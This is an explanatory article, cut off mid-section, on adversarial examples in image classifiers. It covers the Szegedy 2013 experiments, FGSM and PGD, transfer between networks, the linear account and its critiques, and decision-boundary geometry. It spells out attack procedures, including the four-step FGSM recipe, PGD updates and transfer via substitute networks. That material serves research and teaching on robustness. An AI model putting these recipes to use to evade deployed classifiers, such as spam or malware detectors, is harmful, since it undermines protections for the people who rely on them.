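# Adversarial examples: how a small change flips a neural network's output, and why its behaviour in one region does not predict its behaviour in another

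## What an adversarial example is and how the effect was found

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Most research on these examples concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "ostrich". For example, a classifier correctly labels a picture "cat" but labels an altered copy "ostrich". A person still sees a cat in the copy and usually cannot tell it from the original. The attacker can pick the wrong label in advance, according to the US standards agency NIST's vocabulary of attacks on machine learning (2025).

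The effect is strange because the same classifiers do so well on pictures they weren't trained on. A network can label 98 of 100 new handwritten digits correctly even though some tiny change to each one would make it give a wrong answer.

### Pictures as points

A digital picture is a list of numbers. The images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have long used for testing, measure 28 by 28 grey pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs three numbers per pixel, or 150,528. Treating each number as a coordinate makes the picture a single point in a space with 784 or 150,528 dimensions, called the input space. Two pictures are close together in this space when their pixels nearly agree, so two photographs of the same chair from different sides may be far apart.

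A classifier f assigns a label to every point of the space, including the points that look like static. A neural network uses the pixel values and its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit. The label is the class with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how bad an answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over a set of labelled pictures.

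A gradient is the list of rates at which one quantity changes as each of several others changes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. A search for an adversarial example keeps the parameters fixed and uses the input gradient, which gives how fast the loss or a logit rises as each pixel gets brighter.

All the points the network gives the same label make up that label's decision region. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the two labels' logits are equal and the label switches. An adversarial example is a misclassified point that lies close to a correctly classified picture but across a boundary from it.

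Calling an altered picture "close" to the original requires a way to measure the change, which is called the perturbation and written δ. Its L2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Its L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. Experimenters usually fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest size they allow. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) also lists the L0 norm, which counts the altered pixels. None of these norms measures what people notice, and the paper treats the choice of measure as an open question.

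A picture of four pixels is enough to see the parts work together. Let x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), let there be two classes, A and B, and let the logits be

- A: 2x₁ + x₃
- B: x₂ + 2x₄

The logits are 1.7 and 1.5, so the label is A, with a probability of 55% and, if A is correct, a loss of 0.60. The lead of A over B is 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄, and its gradient is (2, −1, 1, −2). Moving each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that shrinks the lead gives δ = (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, +0.05). The logits become 1.55 and 1.65, the loss rises to 0.74, and the label changes to B. This δ has an L∞ norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of 0.1. Brightening all four pixels by 0.05 gives a perturbation with the same norms, but the lead stays at 0.2 because the pixels' effects on it cancel.

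### Two senses of "distant"

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a neural network's output flips. This has little to do with the fact that a network's behaviour in one region of inputs does not predict its behaviour in another. Describing adversarial examples as small changes in one place that alter the network's behaviour in a distant place confuses the two.

A small change to a picture of a cat can move it into the region of input space that a trained network labels "ostrich", even though the altered picture is still far from real pictures of ostriches. The change doesn't affect the network's output for any other picture, because that output depends only on the other picture and the network's parameters, and both stay the same.

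A training step at one picture, by contrast, changes the parameters, and every output depends on them, so the step can also change the output at a distant picture. Suppose someone wants a larger lead for A at the four-pixel picture x above and raises A's weight on the first pixel from 2 to 2.5. The lead at x grows from 0.2 to 0.5. The picture (1, 0.5, 0, 0.9) is about 0.75 away from x, more than seven times the length of the adversarial perturbation. Its logit for A rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while its logit for B stays at 2.3, so its label switches from B to A.

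The 2013 discovery concerned networks whose weights were fixed. It therefore covered only the effect of a small change to an input, which can move that input into the region the network assigns to another class, even though real examples of that class lie far away.

### Attacks on simpler classifiers

The idea of fooling a classifier by editing its input is older than the study of deep networks. NIST traces the idea to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and the practice to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Those filters were linear. Each word had a weight, and the filter added up the weights, much as the four-pixel example adds up pixels. Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017), their history of the field, that attackers altered the words with the largest weights first, so that a few edits got the message through and left it readable.

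Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel. Such a machine compares an input with stored training examples and adds up the weighted similarities. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past the detector, and they credited its nonlinearity for this. Biggio and Roli think the attack was good enough to fool linear classifiers but too crude for nonlinear ones.

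*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack that uses the input gradient to get malicious PDFs past a classifier. The attack started from a malicious file, took small steps that lowered the classifier's "malicious" score, and moved the point back whenever it exceeded a maximum distance from the start. The features were counts of keywords in the file, and the attack could only add keywords, since removing them might break the PDF. Linear support vector machines almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions, and those with a nonlinear kernel took somewhat more.

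Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much harder to fool because their score was nearly flat over large parts of the input space, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. This had little to do with how well they classified PDFs. The search resumed when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew it towards regions with many legitimate files. They also observed that following the gradient tends to lead into regions with hardly any data, where training does little to constrain the score.

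The same paper has a small demonstration on MNIST in which the classifier labels an altered "3" as a "7", though the image hardly resembles a 7. The experiment used a linear support vector machine trained on 100 digits, although Biggio and Roli later described it as an attack on nonlinear learners. The first adversarial examples on deep image networks came from other work.

### The experiment of Szegedy and colleagues

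In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see what deep networks had learned and did not have an attacker in mind. They expected the background to shift or the object to change shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

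Their paper contrasts the result with an assumption of the time. Deep networks were thought to generalise far from their training data. The argument was that the stack of nonlinear layers lets a network give sensible probabilities in regions with no training example nearby, such as those that hold a familiar object from a new viewpoint. Arguments of this kind assumed that networks were also reliable close to the training data, so that for a small enough radius ε around a training picture x, every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε would get a high probability of the correct class. Some such radius exists for any network whose logits vary continuously and which is confidently right at x, so the important question is whether it is large enough to cover all the changes that a person would not notice.

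To find out, they posed an optimisation problem. Given a picture x with m pixel values and a wrong label l,

- minimise ‖r‖₂
- subject to f(x + r) = l
- and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last line keeps every pixel between black and white, so that the result is a valid picture. The problem is to find the closest picture that the network labels l. Solving this exactly is hard, so they instead minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), and searched over the constant c for a small perturbation that still produced l. The loss here is the one for the wrong label l, so lowering it pushes the picture towards that label. Their method, box-constrained L-BFGS (a standard routine that uses gradients), would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest level. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the distances they report are upper bounds, and a closer adversarial example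 may exist in every case.

They ran it on small MNIST networks, on AlexNet, the best-known photograph classifier of the time, and on a network with about a billion parameters that Google had trained on YouTube images. For every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. The average distortion over 64 AlexNet examples was 0.0065, which is under two levels on a scale of 255 grey levels. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel value (the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values). The AlexNet examples they printed were drawn at random, and the network classified all of them as "ostrich".

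The MNIST results are the most detailed. The next table gives, for six classifiers, the distortion at which accuracy on the training pictures fell to 0%, the error under random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the error on pictures that Szegedy and colleagues had perturbed to fool the network with two layers of 100 units. Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters.

| Classifier | Training error, clean | Test error, clean | Distortion for 0% accuracy | Error under noise of 0.1 | Error on examples made for the 100-100 network |
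|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 28.9% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 100% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 6.6% |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 2% |

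A distortion of 0.06 on a 784-pixel picture has an L2 norm of about 1.7. It lowered the 100-100 network's accuracy on its own training pictures from 100% to zero, while larger random noise had no effect. Szegedy and colleagues also tried much stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white and about sixteen times the adversarial distortion. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Networks of this kind therefore tolerate a lot of random noise, and testing them only with random noise will not reveal their weakness to adversarial distortions.

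A linear classifier, with no hidden layers, failed at about the same distortion as the deep networks, so depth is not necessary for the effect. Heavier weight decay raised the distortion needed to fool the linear classifier to 0.14, but that version misclassified one in five clean digits.

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the instability inside AlexNet. For each of its eight layers, they computed an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small product would have proved that tiny perturbations cannot change the output much. They noted that the large product does not prove that the network is unstable, because there may be no input for which every layer stretches the difference by the maximum amount.

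Another experiment fed adversarial examples back into training. A 100-100 network trained this way got below 1.2% test error, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when training also included perturbations of the hidden layers' outputs. These error rates were measured on unaltered digits, so they don't show whether the new network was harder to fool.

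### Examples that fool a second network

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples were accidents of a particular training run by giving examples made for one network to others. If each network had its own accidental weak spots, a perturbation tuned to one should not fool another. They found that examples made for one network could also fool others, an effect now known as transfer.

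Results between architectures were mixed. The last column of the table above has to be compared with the clean training error beside it. The heavily decayed linear classifier got 21.1% of the transferred examples wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the clean pictures wrong, so the transferred examples did not raise its error. The lightly decayed one's error rose from 6.7% on clean pictures to 28.9% on transferred examples. Between the two deep networks, the error was 6.6% on examples transferred from the smaller to the larger and 20.3% in the other direction.

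In the more telling test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures into two disjoint halves. They trained two networks with different architectures on the first half and a third network on the second. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits. The researchers then perturbed the test digits to make each network in turn misclassify them, first by the minimal amount (a distortion of about 0.06) and then in the same direction with the distortion increased to 0.1.

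| Perturbation | Error of 100-100, first half | Error of 123-456, first half | Error of 100-100, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for 100-100, first half, minimal | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same, stretched to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for 123-456, first half, minimal | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| The same, stretched to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for 100-100, second half, minimal | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
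| The same, stretched to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Minimal adversarial examples made for the 100-100 network trained on the first half of the data fooled its twin, trained on the second half, 5.9% of the time, not much more than the 2.4% for noise. Minimal perturbations are a strict test of transfer because they stop just past the first network's boundary, and a second network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly. Enlarged to 0.1, the same perturbations caused errors 43% of the time, against 2.7% for noise of that size. A perturbation direction that causes errors in one network therefore often causes them in the other, even though the two share no training images.

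This rules out the idea that adversarial examples are just quirks of the particular pictures a network trained on. But both halves come from the same collection of digits, and both networks learned by the same procedure, so either similarity could be responsible. NIST describes how attackers who cannot see inside a target network have since used transfer by building perturbations on a substitute network.

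The paper appeared at ICLR, which later named it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start the study of adversarial attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

### The pocket conjecture

Szegedy and colleagues ended their paper by asking how a network that generalises well can misclassify pictures that look just like ordinary ones. They conjectured that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" of the input space. These pockets would be so rare that a test set practically never contains a point from one, but also dense, much as the rational numbers are dense along the number line, so that one lies near virtually every test picture. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such points occur.

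The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally true, because logits vary continuously with the pixels. If one class has the highest logit at some point, it also has the highest logit throughout a small ball around that point, so the ball contains no adversarial examples. A looser version, in which many small pockets of adversarial examples are scattered through the correctly classified region, fits the experimental results, since optimisation always found an adversarial example and random noise almost never did.

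A single flat decision boundary near the input can also explain why a small adversarial change causes errors when larger random noise does not, because a small step reaches the boundary only if it goes in the right direction. The linear classifier trained with light weight decay in the paper's table has convex decision regions with flat boundaries, so it has no pockets. It still failed at an adversarial distortion of 0.062, while random noise of 0.1 left it no worse than on clean digits. For a deep network, error rates alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the pocket conjecture, and testing the conjecture required later measurements of the decision regions themselves.

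## How many tiny changes add up to a different answer

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks fail on adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear classifiers. They based this explanation on the 2013 finding that linear classifiers fail too. Earlier guesses had instead blamed the extreme irregularity of deep networks.

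### The linear account

An ordinary digital picture stores each colour value in steps of 1/255 of the range from dark to bright. A classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than one step, since the file format throws them away. A linear classifier reacts anyway. Its score for a class is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where w is the list of weights, and adding a perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest possible shift comes from moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

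- δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ)
- shift in the score = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Every term in this sum is tiny, but they all have the same sign. If the weights have an average size of m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixel values n while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

Suppose instead that we flip a coin for each value to decide whether it goes up or down by ε. Most of the terms now cancel. The shift is zero on average, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), or ε times the Euclidean length of w.

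A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 1/255, the chosen perturbation shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. The random one typically shifts it by 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. The chosen perturbation's shift is larger by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. If the score is the correct label's lead over one rival and starts at 3, the network gives the correct label a probability of 95%. The chosen perturbation cuts this to about 5%, and the random one leaves it at 95%. For a random perturbation to typically shift the score by 5.9, each value would have to change by about 1.5, which is more than the whole range from dark to bright.

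The ratio is the sum of the |wᵢ| divided by the Euclidean length of w. It is largest when all the weights have equal size, and it falls to 1 when the score depends on a single pixel value. The effect therefore requires a score that depends on many pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Designers carefully tune networks with S-shaped units so that the units stay mostly on the straight middle part of the curve. The researchers therefore expected that a perturbation computed as if the network were linear would fool the real network too.

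### The fast gradient sign method

The attack that follows from this idea is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Near a picture x with correct label y, the loss after a small perturbation is roughly the loss at x plus g·δ, where g is the input gradient. This is the linear case again with g in place of w, so the best perturbation within the budget is

δ = ε · sign(g)

The attack has four steps:

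1. Run the network on x and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to get gradients, but take the gradient with respect to the pixel values.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and multiply it by ε.
4. Add the result to x, and cut off any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

The four-pixel perturbation worked out earlier was an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.05.

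The 2013 method solved an optimisation problem for each picture. FGSM needs only one gradient, but it always makes the largest change allowed, so it doesn't find the smallest change that works. A larger ε makes the network misclassify more often and may also make the change easier to see, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes.

### Projected gradient descent

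FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original picture. If the gradient changes on the way, a full step of ε can overshoot. According to the same survey, Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM to an iterative version in 2016. The general form of that idea is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes many small steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

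Here gₖ is the input gradient of the loss at xₖ, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this means moving any value that differs from the original by more than ε, or falls outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value. For an L2 budget, each step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shortens the total perturbation to length ε if it is longer. The attack increases the loss, but the word "descent" comes from the general optimisation method, which minimises. Attackers often run the search from several random starting points within the budget, because a single search can get stuck.

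Two pixels are enough to show the difference. Let both start at mid-grey, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to them, and let the lead of the correct label be

0.22 − δ₁ − δ₂ + 3 · max(0, δ₂ − 0.08)

Brightening the second pixel lowers the lead at first, but beyond 0.08, further brightening raises the lead. With a budget of 0.2 and PGD steps of 0.1, the two attacks go as follows.

| Attack | δ₁ | δ₂ | Lead |
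|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| FGSM | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| PGD, step 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

FGSM fails because it pushes the second pixel past the bend. PGD reverses the second pixel's direction after the first step and makes the network output the wrong label at the third, where the projection also limits δ₁ to 0.2 instead of 0.3. The attack that Biggio and colleagues ran on PDF files also took repeated gradient steps and kept the total change within a limit.

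*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) classifies attacks like FGSM as one-step and attacks like PGD as iterative. Both normally need the network's parameters to compute the gradient, which makes them "white-box" attacks. A network that withstands FGSM may still fail against PGD, so a stronger attack would cause error rates at least as high as those from 2014.

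### The measurements of 2014

Most of the 2014 experiments used maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. The next table gives error rates on FGSM examples and, where the paper reports it, the average probability the classifier assigned to its wrong answers. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error | Confidence |
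|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and people can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit easily. In their photograph example, they used an ε of 0.007, which is about one step in the file format's pixel values after the network, GoogLeNet, rescaled its input.

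Averaging the twelve networks tested whether adversarial examples are quirks of single networks that cancel out in a group. They mostly don't cancel out, since the group misclassified 87.9% of even the examples made against only one of its networks. The generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, did no better.

The RBF network is the exception. It still got more than half of the altered digits wrong, but with almost no confidence. Its units respond more weakly the farther an input is from a stored centre, whereas a linear score keeps growing with distance. When the researchers fed the classifiers images of random Gaussian noise, the maxout network assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, softmax regression in 59.8%, and the RBF network in none. But the RBF network generalised poorly, and the deeper versions the researchers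 tried to train had high error on the training set.

The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, they should share its weak directions and make the same mistakes. When softmax regression and a maxout network both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%, still far above chance with nine wrong digits to choose from. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes, but not all of them.

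For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a given ε. Training the classifier on these worst-case inputs amounts to subtracting ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) from the correct label's lead before computing the loss. One such classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

For deep networks, the team used adversarial training, which adds inputs perturbed at each step to raise the loss. Their loss gave equal weight to clean digits and fresh FGSM examples. This lowered a maxout network's error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. The larger network's error on FGSM examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% without adversarial training. It remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the examples it got wrong.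 The tests did not include PGD attacks.

### Why random noise is a poor test

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training on random noise, which takes less computation than training on chosen perturbations. A maxout network trained on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε misclassified 90.4%. Random noise has an average effect of zero on any weighted sum, so it rarely gives the network a hard example.

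Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, worked out how rarely noise exposes an adversarial weakness. Let a picture with n values lie at distance d from a flat decision boundary, and add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius r around the picture, with r at least d. The chance that the noise carries the picture across the boundary is at most

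½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

To cross the boundary, noise must move the input at least d straight towards it. Noise of length r spreads over n directions, so its component in any one of them is typically about r/√n. In two dimensions, noise with a radius of ten times d would cross about 44% of the time. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, noise with the same radius would cross at most about one time in ten million. This bound shrinks exponentially with n, so a tester using random noise may need an enormous number of samples to see a single failure, even if an attacker could cause one with a change a tenth of the size.

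The same geometry fits the 2013 results on MNIST. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an image by only about 0.1 in any given direction, which is far less than the length of the adversarial perturbations.

Sutton and colleagues then compared attacks with random noise on real networks. For three collections of small pictures, they trained networks to tell two classes apart. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. They searched along the gradient for the shortest change to each picture that fooled the network. When they found one, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball around the picture, with a radius that was a multiple of that change's length. They counted the picture as sensitive to noise if any of the 2,000 changed its label. The figures are for test pictures, and those for the two-class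 tasks are medians.

| Pictures | Fooled by the attack | Of these, sensitive to noise at 5 times the length | At 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST, two classes | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs, two classes | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | almost none | 1.4% |

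As the theory predicts, noise worked worst as a test on ImageNet, where the pictures have by far the most values. The numbers for smaller pictures fit less well. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 pictures should have been sensitive to noise at ten times the length, even with 2,000 tries each, but about 40% were. Either the boundary often bends towards the picture, or it often lies closer than the attack measured, which is possible because the attack searched in only one direction. So the formula explains why noise is a weak test but doesn't predict how weak it will be for a given network.

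Training on noise didn't help here either. When the noise could change each pixel by up to the full range from dark to bright, the accuracy of a network that separated aeroplanes from cars fell from 96.45% to 84% on clean test pictures. The share of correctly classified pictures on which the attack could fool the network fell from 86.88% to 74.4%. For cars and birds, accuracy fell from 96.65% to 88.4%, and that share rose from 86.08% to 98.81%.

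Noise works well as a test in one case, when the two classes touch. Sutton and colleagues considered two classes of data that fill two half-balls, with the boundary between their flat faces. If the faces touch, most points in high dimensions lie within about 1/√n of the boundary, where n is the number of dimensions, and noise of a fixed size moves a point towards the boundary by about the same distance. The chance that noise changes the label then stays above a fixed level however large n becomes. If there is any fixed gap between the classes, that chance shrinks exponentially as n grows. The classifier that looks safest under noise may therefore just have a gap between its classes that noise is too weak to cross.

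### Linear classifiers that resist small changes

The summing argument explains why a chosen perturbation has a much larger effect than a random one, but it less clearly explains why such a small perturbation is enough. A chosen perturbation changes a linear classifier's label when ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) exceeds the lead of the correct label. The size of perturbation needed therefore depends on how large the lead is compared with the sum of the weights' sizes, and the lead is also a sum over all n pixel values.

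In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that if the pixels and weights keep the same distribution as n grows, the score grows as fast as the shift, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51. Linear support vector machines had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

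They also built a classification problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random static in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned weights near 0 for the left half and near 1 for the right. With weights of exactly 0 and 1, a white right half gives a score of 5,000, which is 2,500 above the midpoint between the classes. Changing every pixel by 1/255 shifts the score by only about 20. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then no longer be sure of the class either.

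Linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is not enough to cause adversarial examples, so Goodfellow and colleagues' statement that it is sufficient is wrong if taken literally. The black-and-white problem has 10,000 dimensions and a linear classifier, but no adversarial examples. Something else must bring the boundary close to the data. Tanay and Griffin proposed that training can leave the boundary tilted towards the data along directions in which the data barely vary.

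They also doubted that the failures of linear classifiers on MNIST are the same phenomenon as the failures of deep networks on photographs. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier of 3s and 7s is visible and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while the one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible unless amplified and looks like fine-grained noise. This weakens the argument from the linear case, though a difference in appearance doesn't prove a difference in cause.

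### Controlled tests on neural networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into many pieces, and within each piece the logits are linear functions of the pixels plus a constant. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line passes from one piece into the next. They applied it to lines from test pictures to the FGSM examples made from them. If the network were linear over that distance, the whole line would lie in one piece.

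The path from the original picture crossed many pieces, and the gradient at its start differed from the gradients further along by more than 250% on average, so the slopes of the pieces varied substantially. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random line. But for a quarter of the FGSM lines the ratio was 0.99 or less, so adversarial directions are not always more irregular than random ones.

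Sotoudeh and Thakur took this to falsify the basic assumption of the linear account. It does rule out the strict version, in which a picture and its adversarial copy share one linear piece. A looser version could survive, because the change in the loss depends only on the slope along the perturbation, which can keep its sign while the rest of the gradient changes a lot. FGSM's success shows that the gradient at the original picture often points towards a boundary, even if it doesn't describe the network accurately all the way there.

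Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input. They left open whether this smoother behaviour makes a network robust or results from its robustness. The finding is harder to reconcile with the expectation in the 2014 paper that resistance would require more nonlinear networks.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, varied one suspected cause at a time. To weaken linearity, they trained MNIST networks with increasing weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Networks with smaller weights were less confident, but accuracy under FGSM followed no clear order, and the curves for different amounts of weight decay crossed repeatedly. The researchers concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers, but that these accuracy curves alone don't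 link it to the loss of accuracy. The drop in confidence may not come from reduced linearity either, because halving the last layer's weights and biases lowers the confidence of every answer without moving any boundary or making the network less linear.

They next replaced the last layer with units that measure similarity to learned patterns, much like the RBF network of 2014, and no longer required the class probabilities to add up to 1. As the attacks grew stronger, these networks became less confident, and their accuracy levelled off well above that of the ordinary ones. The team used only FGSM, because a weak attack makes differences easier to see. But a one-step attack like FGSM can fail just because the gradient is nearly zero at the starting point, as happened to the early gradient attacks on PDF classifiers, so this result may overstate how robust the new networks were.

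Their most informative test changed only how the classes lay in the input space, keeping the architecture (ResNet-50), the picture size and the number of classes (11) fixed. In the first dataset, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so pictures from different classes were often closer together than pictures from the same class. The second dataset used 11 ordinary ImageNet categories. In the third, each class was static drawn from its own narrow band of brightness, such as values from 0 to 23 out of 255. The networks trained on editing styles were the easiest to fool, and those trained on brightness bands were the hardest. When the researchers let the bands overlap, robustness fell. The space between classes therefore made a large difference to robustness, even among networks with the same number of inputs and the same nearly linear parts.

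## The shape of decision regions around an input

The space between classes affects how easily an attacker can fool a network, but we can't infer from it what the decision regions look like around a particular picture. We also need to know how near the boundary is, in how many directions it is near, and whether the areas beyond it are isolated pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues conjectured, or parts of large connected regions.

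### How near the boundary is

An attack with a fixed budget is a poor way to measure the distance to a decision boundary, because the misclassified point it returns may lie well past the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, searched for the nearest boundary point directly. They minimised the L2 distance from the picture to a point where two classes have equal probability and no other class has a higher one. Their 12-layer network classified CIFAR-10 pictures as ships or planes. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, numbers that describe a picture's main patterns, instead of pixels. For one picture, an attack with a budget of 0.5 ended at a distance of 0.494, but the nearest boundary point they found was only 0.178 away. For another, the nearest boundary point was 2.14 away, so an attack with the same budget would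 have found nothing.

They also estimated the distance to the boundary with a shortcut suggested by the linear account, dividing the winning label's lead by the length of its gradient. Except very close to the boundary, this estimate was too low, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. Following the gradient until the label changed worked much better. The crossing point was on average only 6% farther away than the nearest boundary point, although for 7% of the pictures the path left the valid range of pixel values first. The gradient at a picture therefore usually points towards a nearby stretch of boundary, even when it gives a poor estimate of its distance.

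In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary in different directions on MNIST. The boundary was nearest in an adversarial direction, farther away toward the closest test picture from another class, and farthest toward a random point with another label. For a neural network, the adversarial distance averaged 1.64, or 0.059 per pixel, almost the same as the distortion that fooled the small networks of 2013. A second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first's along the same line. This fits the 2013 finding that slightly larger perturbations transferred much more often than minimal ones.

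### How many directions lead to it

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the input. A perturbation of length L reaches it if its component straight toward the boundary is at least d. If several perturbations of length L are all at right angles to one another, at most (L/d)² of them can reach the boundary, because the squared components of a unit vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. With L = 5d, up to 25 perpendicular perturbations can reach the same flat boundary.

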